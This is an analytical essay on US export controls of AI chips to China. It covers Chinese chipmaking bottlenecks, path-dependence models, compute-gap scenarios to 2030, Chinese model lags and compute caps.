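A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, but this requires more power, space and links between chips. Matching the peak speed of 1,000 B200s takes about 3,000 910Cs, which draw 2.1 megawatts instead of 1. FDD (2025), a publication of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues that these extra requirements make it harder for Chinese firms to compete with American ones.

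### What Chinese factories lack

Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with lithography machines. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is almost their only maker. In 2019 the US government persuaded the Netherlands to cancel a licence to export one to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. SMIC has had to rely on older machines, which cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so it splits each pattern into several coarser ones and prints them on top of one another. SMIC reached the 7-nanometre generation this way in 2022, which Harithas says was well beyond what experts had thought possible.

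The workaround is expensive, because every extra exposure takes machine time and can introduce errors. Blablová and Rahman put SMIC's yield (the share of its chips that work) at this generation below 50 percent, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. If a finished wafer (the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts its chips) costs both companies the same, SMIC pays at least 1.8 times as much for each working chip. But raising the yield from 50 to 90 percent would give SMIC 80 percent more working chips from the same machines, so experience can partly make up for a ban on new machines.

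China's chipmaking equipment industry is still small. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, calculated that Chinese companies supplied 9.6 percent of the equipment that customers in China bought in 2023, while the research firm Bernstein put the figure at 15 percent. Nearly all of this equipment was for making older generations of chips.

Chinese chipmakers have meanwhile stocked up on foreign machines. The three largest US equipment makers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere every year from 2016 to 2024. By mid-2024, ASML's chief executive expected Chinese customers to buy less because they were struggling to absorb what they had already bought. These stocks make it hard to judge how independent the industry has become, because China could increase its chip output for years with foreign machines while making little progress on its own.

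SMIC's monthly capacity rose from about 1.02 million to 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers in the year to September 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. But that total covers every kind of chip SMIC makes, including many for products such as cars and appliances, so it doesn't show how much capacity is available for advanced AI chips. An industry expert quoted in the article said the most advanced lithography machines were still a bottleneck. Huawei had reportedly been testing its own prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, with volume production planned for 2027.

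High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is another obstacle. An AI processor is of little use without it, so the scarcer of the two components limits output. A company with 500,000 processors and enough memory for 200,000 can sell only 200,000, and subsidizing processor factories would not change that. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that Chinese memory makers were already producing an older type, HBM2, and planned to ship HBM3 by 2026. Yet *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume in November 2026. Huawei sells chips with own-brand memory but has not disclosed who makes it.

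The shortage of memory has also made domestic chips more expensive. In September 2026, the Russian news site CNews reported that Chinese manufacturers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent within two months as foreign memory prices rose. A Chinese laboratory that switches from Nvidia to a domestic chip may therefore still depend on foreign suppliers for memory.

### Software

Forced adoption should help most with software, because improving software depends more on having users than on having lithography machines. Nvidia introduced CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips, in 2007. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers often describe it as unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese developers trained more than 90 percent of 130 language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. The first model reportedly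 trained entirely on Chinese chips appeared in January 2024.

Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other large customers to adapt their programs to its chips. Each adaptation takes a lot of work once and makes the next one easier, so a ban that pushes many customers to switch together can bring about a shift that a slightly better chip could not. The results are clearest in inference (running finished models). Companies such as ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei chips for inference and save their Nvidia chips for training. Tao reports that an open-source project now supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro on several kinds of Ascend system.

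Moving inference to domestic chips helps training indirectly. If a company uses 60 of its 100 Nvidia chips to serve customers, moving that work to domestic chips makes the 60 available for research, even if nobody can train a leading model on a domestic chip. Replacing only some foreign chips can therefore help a laboratory more than the quality of the domestic chips suggests.

### What China was doing anyway

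Domestic production counts as an offset only if it would not have happened without the controls, and China had wanted its own chip industry long before the modern controls began. A government plan from 2006 called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. According to Allen, a 2015 roadmap for the Made in China 2025 programme called for domestic companies to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020 and 30 percent of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. It also called for Chinese EUV machines before 2030. Allen dates the modern controls to April 2018, when the United States stopped sales of American chips to the telecommunications company ZTE.

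China's national chip funds of 2014, 2019 and 2024 were worth 139, 204 and 344 billion yuan, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first, and the third was 69 percent larger than the second. The controls may explain some of that growth, but China already had a large programme before them.

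The ZTE ban made Chinese companies more anxious to replace American technology. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American products from YMTC's supply chain. No significant US controls applied to YMTC yet, but it was preparing for controls it expected.

Demand for domestic equipment does not ensure that Chinese companies can make it, though. Allen's figures show that research spending at eight large Chinese equipment makers grew very quickly after 2015 and somewhat more slowly after 2021, so they do not show a boom that began with the controls. He suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 gave these companies more customers while they could still buy American parts and expertise. The 2022 rules cut off that access. Stockpiling is another possible explanation for the slowdown, since Chinese chipmakers that had stockpiled foreign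 machines needed fewer domestic ones for a time.

Chinese industries have also caught up without any controls. The United States did not restrict equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates the production of both. In electric cars, Tesla trained local suppliers after it came to Shanghai, and they now supply its Chinese competitors. Both cases undermine the idea that Chinese industry needs a foreign ban to make progress, though neither proves that controls would have stopped China.

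Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, cited a report that the controls had helped China clear bottlenecks in its technology supply chain and that Chinese companies had benefited. Those companies' gains do not show that China has more or better chips than it would have had without the controls. A company that makes a substitute for a banned product can gain customers even if the substitute is worse, and it might have grown anyway on state money.

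### Whether a temporary ban has permanent effects

If the United States lifted the controls, Chinese companies might go back to Nvidia or stay with domestic chips. Which they chose would depend on how strong path dependence is, which Acemoglu's 2002 paper represents with a parameter, δ (delta). If δ is 0, an advance in one technology makes further research on both technologies easier to the same degree, while if δ is 1, it helps only further research on the same technology.

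The model can be adapted to chips. Let N_D and N_F be the stocks of technology for domestic and foreign chips, and let D and F be the capacity to make each kind for Chinese users. The return on research into domestic chips, relative to foreign ones, is

k × (D / F)^((σ−1)/σ) × (N_D / N_F)^(δ − 1/σ)

where k stands for anything else that favours one side, such as a subsidy. When σ is above 1, a ban that cuts F raises the return on domestic research. The last term determines whether the change outlives the ban. If δ is below 1/σ, the technology that is behind offers the better return, so research drifts back to the old balance once the ban ends. If δ is above 1/σ, the technology that is ahead offers the better return, and its lead grows. Close substitutes have a high σ and therefore a low 1/σ, so competition between foreign and domestic chips could well be of this self-reinforcing kind. Software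 makes it more likely, because every program written for CUDA is a reason to write the next one for CUDA too.

Suppose δ is 0.5, σ is 4 and domestic technology starts at one sixteenth of the foreign level. A ban then lasts long enough for domestic technology to reach half the foreign level. The table gives the relative return on domestic research when both kinds of chip are freely available and D equals F. Research moves toward domestic chips when this return is above 1.

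| Domestic technology relative to foreign | No state support (k = 1) | State support (k = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16, before the ban | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1/2, after the ban | 0.84 | 1.26 |

When the ban ends, researchers go back to foreign chips unless there is state support, even though domestic technology has improved eightfold relative to foreign technology. With that support, they stay with domestic chips because domestic technology has passed the tipping point, which is then about a fifth of the foreign level. Neither the ban nor this subsidy would have been enough alone. But a subsidy that more than doubled the return would have started the switch without any ban, and the US controls would then have affected only when it happened.

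Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hémous studied this kind of tipping point in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012). In their model, dirty technology starts ahead of clean technology, so researchers keep improving it unless a government intervenes. A temporary tax on dirty production, together with a subsidy for clean research, can keep researchers working on clean technology until it catches up. If the two technologies are close enough substitutes, researchers then stay with the clean one after the policy ends. The longer the government waits, the further ahead dirty technology gets and the longer the intervention has to last.

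If foreign chips are treated like dirty technology in the 2012 model, a US export ban works like a tax that Beijing might have liked to impose itself. An important difference is that dirty technology stops improving in the model once researchers move to clean technology. Nvidia's engineers will keep improving their chips for the rest of the world whatever happens in China. Domestic technology has to improve faster than foreign technology to reach the tipping point, but the peak speed of Huawei's best chip fell from 38 percent of the Western level in 2022 to 33 percent in 2024. Chinese software may have done better relative to Western software, but nobody has measured it in a comparable way.

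### Does selling chips keep China dependent?

Huang and ITIF cite path dependence as a reason to sell chips to China. If Chinese laboratories keep buying from Nvidia, they argue, domestic designers will never get the customers they need to catch up. ITIF would still restrict chipmaking equipment because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". The two policies are consistent, since selling chips reduces China's incentive to make its own and restricting equipment makes it harder to do so.

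ITIF's argument is stronger than its main example, Huawei. ITIF credits US restrictions with speeding up the company, which moved production of its Ascend chips from Taiwan to mainland China and by 2022 had a slightly better chip than before. But over the same three years, Huawei's best chip went from twice as fast as Nvidia's best to 38 percent as fast. ITIF also reported in 2025 that analysts expected Huawei's new chips to match the H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost. In DeepSeek's tests, the 910C had about 60 percent of the H100's performance. At that price, it would be no cheaper for the same amount of work.

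The case for selling chips to China depends in part on whether sales reduce investment in domestic chips. Sales probably reduce private demand for domestic chips. After Nvidia stopped shipping H200s, analysts told the Global Times that Chinese companies would have to revise their plans and that a long halt could speed up the move to domestic chips. State investment is less sensitive to sales, as the chip funds show. Buyers can also learn from their suppliers. Before October 2022, foreign equipment makers trained their Chinese customers and sometimes did contract research for them on advanced manufacturing, according to Allen. In November 2026, Emily Harding of CSIS said that some policymakers felt misled by the claim that chip sales would hold back Chinese industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026). She said that Chinese companies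 had obtained and copied leading technology.

Beijing would also have to accept dependence on US chips, and it shows little sign of doing so. China's policies restrict foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese companies become able to replace them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In 2023 the government banned the American company Micron's memory chips from critical infrastructure, and in 2026 it held back H200s that Washington had agreed to sell. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as trying to do without US chips to drive self-reliance. Chinese laboratories would gladly buy more, but Beijing can let in enough to keep them working while it reserves the rest of the market for Huawei. In that case, US sales would relieve China's shortage without making it more dependent.

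Even if sales delay Chinese chipmaking, they reduce China's compute only if the delay removes more compute than the United States supplies. By May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of roughly 880,000 chips. If these had all been H200s and had all arrived, their combined peak speed would have equaled that of about 350,000 B300s. That is two to six times Huawei's 2026 output, depending on which end of Feith's range is used. It also exceeds Harithas's much higher projection, which comes to at most 290,000 B300-equivalents a year. So even if the sales had shut down Huawei's AI chip production for the whole year, China would have gained compute.

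Over several years the comparison is less one-sided. If domestic output would grow by *g* chips a year and sales of foreign chips delay that growth by *d* years, China makes *d* × *g* fewer chips each year. Sales of *m* chips a year reduce China's total supply only if *d* × *g* is greater than *m*. Huawei planned to raise its output by 200,000 chips in 2025. At that pace, and counting all chips as equal, yearly sales of 880,000 would reduce total supply only if they delayed domestic growth by more than four years. If Chinese output were growing by a million chips a year, a delay of eleven months would be enough.

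Advocates of selling chips to China can reply that the benefit comes later, when the United States cuts off supply and China has no chip industry to fall back on. That would work only if Chinese companies neglected domestic alternatives despite knowing that a cut-off was possible. YMTC's response in 2019 suggests they would not. After the restrictions on ZTE and Huawei and eight years of changing rules, a promise of steady supply would not be very credible.

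Stricter controls are not necessarily better. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation, while the rival can evade very lax ones. Allen concludes from the record of equipment controls that half measures are the worst choice, because they alarm the target enough to start it looking for substitutes but leave it able to buy much of what it needs while it looks.

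### Research at US chip companies

Revenue from sales to China also pays for American research. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), a report for ITIF, estimated that losing all semiconductor sales to China would cost US companies about 77 billion dollars in the first year and lead them to cut research spending by 14 billion, or 24 percent.

Long obtained the second figure by multiplying lost sales by the 17.7 percent of revenue that the industry spent on research in 2024. This assumes that research spending falls in proportion to revenue and that companies cannot sell the chips to anyone else. Neither assumption fits AI chips in 2026, when customers outside China want more than manufacturers can make. The scenario is also far broader than the actual policy, because it covers every kind of semiconductor. If US companies lost only a tenth of their Chinese revenue, research spending would fall by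 about 2 percent under the same method.

Long estimates that mainland Chinese companies would pick up only 9 billion of the 77 billion dollars in lost sales, and that most of the rest would go to South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan. A ban by the United States alone therefore gives Chinese chipmakers a much smaller market than that total suggests. They would gain more if US allies joined in, although wider controls would also make equipment harder to get.

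Leading chip companies have increased their research spending. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a CSIS paper by Andreas Schumacher, used earnings calls to sort 30 such companies from the United States and allied countries by whether the controls had affected them. In the two years after the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both spent about 30 percent more on research than in the two years before. After the October 2022 controls, the affected companies raised their spending by 68 percent and the others by 27 percent.

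The gap after 2022 is weak evidence of the controls' effect. Schumacher points out that the controls applied to chips used for AI, so the affected companies were the ones that profited most from the AI boom. He also mentions government subsidies, the companies' dominant market positions and their close ties to customers and suppliers outside China. Nvidia might have spent even more on research with full access to China. The study rules out a collapse in research at the leading companies, and it doesn't support the claim that controls have already weakened them.

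Companies that did not benefit from a boom have done worse. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani et al., 2025) found that when Chinese customers of US suppliers became subject to export controls, the suppliers' share prices fell, banks lent them less, and their profits and employment declined. The study covered all industries. Lower profits and less credit usually make research harder to fund, though these outcomes don't measure research directly. The number of companies at risk is growing, since the share of US exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, according to *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026).

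US equipment makers adapted by producing more abroad. In 2016 the three largest sold about 1.1 times as much equipment in China as the United States exported there. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, because they shipped more from countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. People in the industry told Allen that much of this shift began as a legal way around controls that applied only to exports from the United States. The companies kept the revenue while moving some manufacturing out of the country.

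The larger risk to US companies is long-term. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* warns that a lasting loss of market share could make it harder for them to fund the next generation of technology, especially if Chinese suppliers begin to compete abroad. Huawei is already exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but as long as it cannot fill its orders at home, exporting chips leaves fewer for Chinese laboratories.

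## From efficiency to capability: who gains and how the gap changes

When a Chinese laboratory finds a way to save compute, American laboratories can often use it too, and they apply it to more chips. Suppose a US laboratory has 600 units of compute, a Chinese one has 100, and their methods are equally good. The Chinese laboratory publishes a method that doubles algorithmic efficiency. Once both use it, effective compute rises from 600 to 1,200 units at the US laboratory and from 100 to 200 at the Chinese one. The Chinese laboratory can do twice as much as before, but the US laboratory still has six times as much effective compute.

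With A for algorithmic efficiency and C for physical compute, the gap in effective compute is

(A_US / A_China) × (C_US / C_China)

A method that both sides use raises both values of A equally, so it leaves the gap unchanged. The gap narrows only while Chinese laboratories have methods that American ones lack. Publishing a method can even widen the gap, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some methods save more compute at larger scale.

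How long a method stays private therefore matters as much as how good it is. Chinese laboratories choose to give up much of this advantage. DeepSeek and Moonshot describe their methods in technical reports and release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A shortage of compute is one reason to do this, since open weights let other organisations run a model on their own computers, as Krywko (2026) points out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Scarce compute can thus encourage a laboratory both to invent efficient methods and to give them away. A laboratory that gives them away may also lose income. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because only real revenue attracts further investment.

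The leading American companies are more secretive. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. American methods still reach China through leaks, independent discovery and researchers who change jobs. But a company that publishes little of its own work can combine its private methods with those in its rivals' reports.

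### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of cheaper training, whether the savings come from better algorithms or better chips. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance because it costs less to reach. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises what each developer can achieve with a given budget, so by the time followers match today's best models, the leader has built better ones.

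Suppose that training a model that can find serious flaws in banking software takes 600 units of effective compute. The US laboratory in the earlier example can train it now. The Chinese laboratory, with 100 units, has to wait until methods are six times as efficient, and by then the US laboratory has 3,600 units. A chip control can therefore only delay China in getting such a model, but it can preserve the US lead for as long as it restricts chips.

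The delay itself has some value. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their better models to find and fix vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where even a much better model may not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped create.

The same gap in effective compute can also matter more for some tasks than for others. Computers have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing and followers catch up. But in a contest such as automated trading, where one side gains what the other loses, the side with a slightly better model can earn most of the profit. Chip controls are therefore likely to do little to hold back routine uses of AI in Chinese industry, but to have a much larger effect where Chinese and American models compete directly.

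### What a compute gap is worth in time

Since methods keep improving, a gap in compute is equivalent to a number of years of algorithmic progress. The following example assumes, for illustration, that algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

A Chinese laboratory with a sixth of the compute matches its US rival if its methods are six times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, a sixfold improvement takes ln 6 / ln 3 = 1.6 years, so the laboratory needs methods that its rival won't have for another 1.6 years. With a 12-fold gap in compute, it needs methods that its rival won't have for another 2.3 years.

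Suppose that tighter controls double the compute gap over two years, while American methods become 9 times as efficient. Chinese methods would have to become 18 times as efficient to keep the gap in effective compute unchanged. That takes a yearly gain of √18, or about 4.2-fold, compared with 3-fold for American methods.

The faster pace helps only if the new methods stay private. If American laboratories learn of each Chinese method six months after its discovery, American methods soon improve at the faster rate too, and the Chinese lead never exceeds six months of progress, or a factor of 2.1 at 4.2-fold a year. That lead would offset the doubling but not the sixfold gap that existed before, and it would offset less if American laboratories had private methods of their own.

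Estimates of the actual rate of progress vary. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by 97.7 percent from 2012 to 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or 2.5-fold a year. Their own estimate was 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. Moonshot reports a similar gain for K3, which it puts at about 2.5 times the efficiency of the previous year's K2.

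| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | Years of progress equal to a 6-fold gap | Years of progress equal to a 12-fold gap | Yearly gain needed to cancel a doubling of the gap in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 2.4-fold |
| 2.1-fold | Language models, Gundlach and colleagues | 2.4 | 3.3 | 3.0-fold |
| 2.5-fold | Language models, earlier estimate | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.5-fold |
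| 3-fold | Illustrative example | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4.2-fold |
| 10-fold | Hypothetical, if AI speeds up research | 0.8 | 1.1 | 14-fold |

When methods improve quickly, a compute gap equals fewer months of progress. But to cancel a doubling of that gap within two years, the side with less compute needs a yearly improvement factor 41 percent higher than the other side's, however fast the field as a whole is progressing.

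### The compute gap to 2030

The gap in these examples is close to current estimates. On 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group published scenarios comparing all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In 2027, the US total is 6 times the Chinese total if Washington lets Chinese companies rent US chips through large American cloud providers, and 12 times if it withdraws the H200 licences and strictly enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access.

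| US policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Weak | 7-fold | 5-fold |
| Looser | Strong | 7-fold | 3-fold |
| Tighter | Weak | 12-fold | 17-fold |
| Tighter | Strong | 12-fold | 5-fold |

For any given growth in Chinese production, the gap in 2030 is wider under the tighter policy. Jensen Huang argues that the policy itself determines that growth. If tighter controls turned weak growth into strong growth, the gap in 2030 would be 5-fold under either policy. China's response would have fully offset the extra controls by then, but only after a period with much less compute. Even this case, which favours Huang's argument, does not produce a reversal by 2030. It also requires Chinese factories to overcome shortages of lithography machines and memory, which stronger demand alone cannot fix.

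Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled course between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changes in who has influence at the White House keep Washington from committing fully to either.

Other estimates of today's gap are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at roughly 7-fold in November 2026, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put it at about 9-fold. A researcher cited in EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) estimated that Chinese-made, legally imported and smuggled chips each provide about a third of the compute inside China. If that is right, removing the smuggled chips would widen a 7-fold gap to more than 10-fold. The researcher stressed that the smuggling figure was especially uncertain.

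National totals can overstate the gap between individual laboratories, because several American companies divide the US total. Parrack puts a leading US laboratory's compute advantage over its Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5-fold. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written by Harithas for CSIS, argues that China needs only enough compute for training runs as large as the leaders', not as much as the United States has. The largest American run used about 100,000 chips, which Harithas thought China could match. But if current trends continue, a single leading model will take millions of chips by 2030, and concentrating China's compute in one place may no longer be enough.

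### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, which did not happen on this index. RAND's main argument was that total compute would matter more than benchmark scores even if China caught up.

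These lags are imprecise. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, a score of 144.6, with a confidence interval from 141.0 to 147.2. OpenAI's o3-mini had reached the bottom of that interval ten months earlier, and xAI's Grok 4 had passed the top less than five months earlier. The lag for this model could therefore be off by two or three months in either direction.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated a shorter lag in December 2026 for the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka measured the time since customers could first use a closed model that scored at least as high on a common index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days before the calculation. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because Moonshot released nothing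 better. On 23 October, when customers could already use Kimi through Moonshot's own service (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), the lag was 52 days.

Raschka also found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as Kimi. Amazon faces no export controls, so access to chips alone doesn't determine which company makes the best open model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

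The measured lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, even unintentionally if its questions end up in the training data. Easy tests also hide differences. SemiAnalysis scored models from several periods against the best result of their time, set at 100. GPT-4o scored 95.5 and DeepSeek-V3 94.1. Scores this close to the top don't show how the two models would differ on harder problems.

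The gap in scores can also change faster than the time lag. In October, Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, ahead of Fable 5.1 and three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Newer American models explain at least some of the change, but the index's tests also change between versions, so the two gaps may not be directly comparable.

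### Forecasts after the November tightening

Most forecasters expect China's lag behind the US to grow under the remote-access rule of November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported a possible lag of up to nine months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected the US lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months. Nine months may not be a change, however, because Wang had put the lead at six to nine months a week before the rule took effect.

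The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model in November but now might not release it until 2027. EconoTimes reports that Tencent had also delayed its next model and that Alibaba would train its next model on Chinese chips.

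Less frequent releases increase the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a laboratory's models are two months behind the frontier when they come out. If it releases a model every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next release, and averages five. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight.

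The delays reflect more than the chip rule. One of the people who spoke about Z.ai attributed part of its delay to American companies' increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, analysts will have to separate the effect of losing chips from that of losing access to American models' answers.

Z.ai's other recent model shows how hard it is to identify an induced innovation. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. The new rule had taken effect only four days earlier, so Z.ai must have developed the design before then, even though the timing makes it look like a quick response to the rule. Older restrictions may have prompted the design, or Z.ai may simply have wanted to cut costs.

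### Why a steady lag settles little

A lag of about seven months could mean that Chinese laboratories are making up for a large shortage of compute or that the shortage makes little difference, and a rough calculation can support either view.

The frontier advances because developers get both better methods and more chips. If efficiency triples each year and the leaders' compute grows 2.6-fold, the rate Epoch AI estimated for the world's total, the leaders' effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year. A laboratory with equal methods and 3.5 times less compute would then be about seven months behind. That matches the measured average lag, so induced innovation would not be needed to explain it. But if the laboratory had 9 times less compute, the expected lag would be about 13 months, and Chinese laboratories would appear to have made up nearly half of it.

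Neither calculation shows what caused the result. Chinese laboratories may have kept up by distilling American models, using chips bought before the rules changed, or renting chips abroad. Even if the measured lag exactly matched the expected one, that would not rule out induced innovation, which might have offset some other disadvantage, such as less money for staff.

The net effect of the controls is the difference between the observed seven-month lag and the lag Chinese models would have had without them. If the lag would have been two months, the controls added five, however many new methods they induced. If it would have been seven months anyway, either the controls had no effect or the response fully offset it. If it would have been ten months, the controls backfired.

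The gap in capability can also widen while the lag in months stays constant. When effective compute at the frontier grows 7.8-fold a year, a seven-month lag amounts to a 3.3-fold gap. If growth speeds up to 20-fold a year, the same lag amounts to a 5.7-fold gap.

The November rule should make these explanations easier to separate, because it should affect some laboratories more than others. Moonshot has relied on overseas compute, while DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for some of its work. If Moonshot falls behind DeepSeek by more than earlier trends would predict, that would suggest the response does not fully make up for the shortage. Researchers would still have to account for how much each company had depended on distillation.

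### If AI automates AI research

The value of a lead of a few months depends on what happens during those months. Rhodium Group describes the use of AI to build better AI, often called recursive self-improvement, as a spectrum. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and get more out of their chips. A model that builds its successor without human help isn't yet possible but may be close. Advocates of strict controls, including Anthropic, think the first country to reach that point could gain a decisive lead.

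When progress speeds up, the same lag in time becomes a larger gap in capability. Suppose that two laboratories have the same fixed amount of compute, and that the leader's methods are six months ahead. While efficiency triples each year, this lead is worth a factor of 1.7 in effective compute. Then the leader automates its research, and its yearly gain rises to 30-fold. The follower does the same six months later. By then the lead has grown to a factor of 5.5, and it stays there if both continue at the new pace.

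A temporary restriction could then have a permanent effect, even if the restricted country later replaced every missing chip. The leader might use its advantage to build stronger cyber defences or win markets before the follower caught up. But the 5.5-fold advantage in the example would be decisive only if the leader could turn it into something the follower could not undo six months later.

Huang and others who expect gradual progress see recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI. Experiments and training runs still take time and compute, so automated researchers may speed up some tasks but still have to wait for these to finish. If so, the follower has time to adopt the same tools, and a six-month lead remains a modest advantage.

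If the decisive period comes in 2027, Rhodium Group's scenarios favour tighter chip controls, because these would make the compute gap 12-fold rather than 7-fold and Chinese factories would have had little time to respond. If it comes in the 2030s, the case for tighter controls depends much more on how strongly they stimulate Chinese chip production. People who agree about induced innovation may therefore disagree about export controls because they expect AI to automate research at different times.

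Parrack argues that the US advantage in compute is worth more than its lead of a few months. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold advantage makes a laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast. But a country with nine times the compute can also run about nine times as many AI workers once its models are equally good. Parrack adds that if China spent half its compute on research, the United States could match that effort and still have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. This assumes that a single American laboratory does the matching, and the ratio would fall to 14 if four competing laboratories each did so.

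A lead in methods is also easier to lose than a lead in chips. Parrack warns that China could erase much of the lead in methods overnight by stealing a model's weights or the secrets behind it. The theft would not change the compute gap, because a copied model still needs chips to run on.

### Limits that bind everyone

Some proposals would slow AI development everywhere, or at least among the leaders. Parrack considers a cap on the compute that US laboratories use for research, but not on the compute they use to serve customers. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that slowing frontier AI development in the United States would require similar restraint from China. According to Rhodium Group, if the United States can safely slow down only when China does too, supporters of a slower pace have a reason to want the strictest possible export controls on chips.

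A worldwide cap on compute would probably redirect more research toward saving compute than an export control does, because an export control leaves most of the world's inventors with no shortage to respond to. Much of the response to a cap would come from the researchers with the most money and the best private methods. But they would also have less compute for experiments, so their total progress could still slow.

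The effect on the gap depends on how governments divide the allowance. If laboratories with 600 and 100 units of compute must each give up half, the leader still has six times as much. If neither may use more than 100 units, the leader loses its advantage in compute and keeps only its advantage in methods and staff. Parrack suggests a version in which the United States would set its research spending at, for example, twice China's and still extend its lead.

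Rising efficiency weakens any fixed cap on compute. If efficiency triples every year, a laboratory limited to 100 units of compute will have effective compute equal to 300 units with today's methods after one year, and 900 after two. To hold effective compute constant, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year, or by about half if efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year. If the cap itself induced more efficiency, they would have to cut it faster. Laboratories that expected these cuts would have a reason to hide their best methods from the regulator.

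Thresholds have the same weakness. Suppose a developer needs a licence for any training run above a certain size. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer with a hundredth of that compute could match a model trained at today's threshold after 4.2 years, without a licence. With annual gains of 2.1-fold, this would take 6.2 years. Similarly, after two years of threefold gains, a cluster at the remote-access rule's threshold of about 760 H200s could do work that now takes more than 6,800 of them. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect oversight of the largest compute users to address the most severe risks only for a time, and want governments to use that time to prepare for wider access.

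If a cap covers only some uses of compute, such as research but not customer service, laboratories will look for ways to learn from the unrestricted uses, for instance by trying out new methods on customers' requests. Research and customer service also become harder to tell apart as AI systems do more of the research, since a chip running a coding agent may be serving a customer or helping to build the next model.

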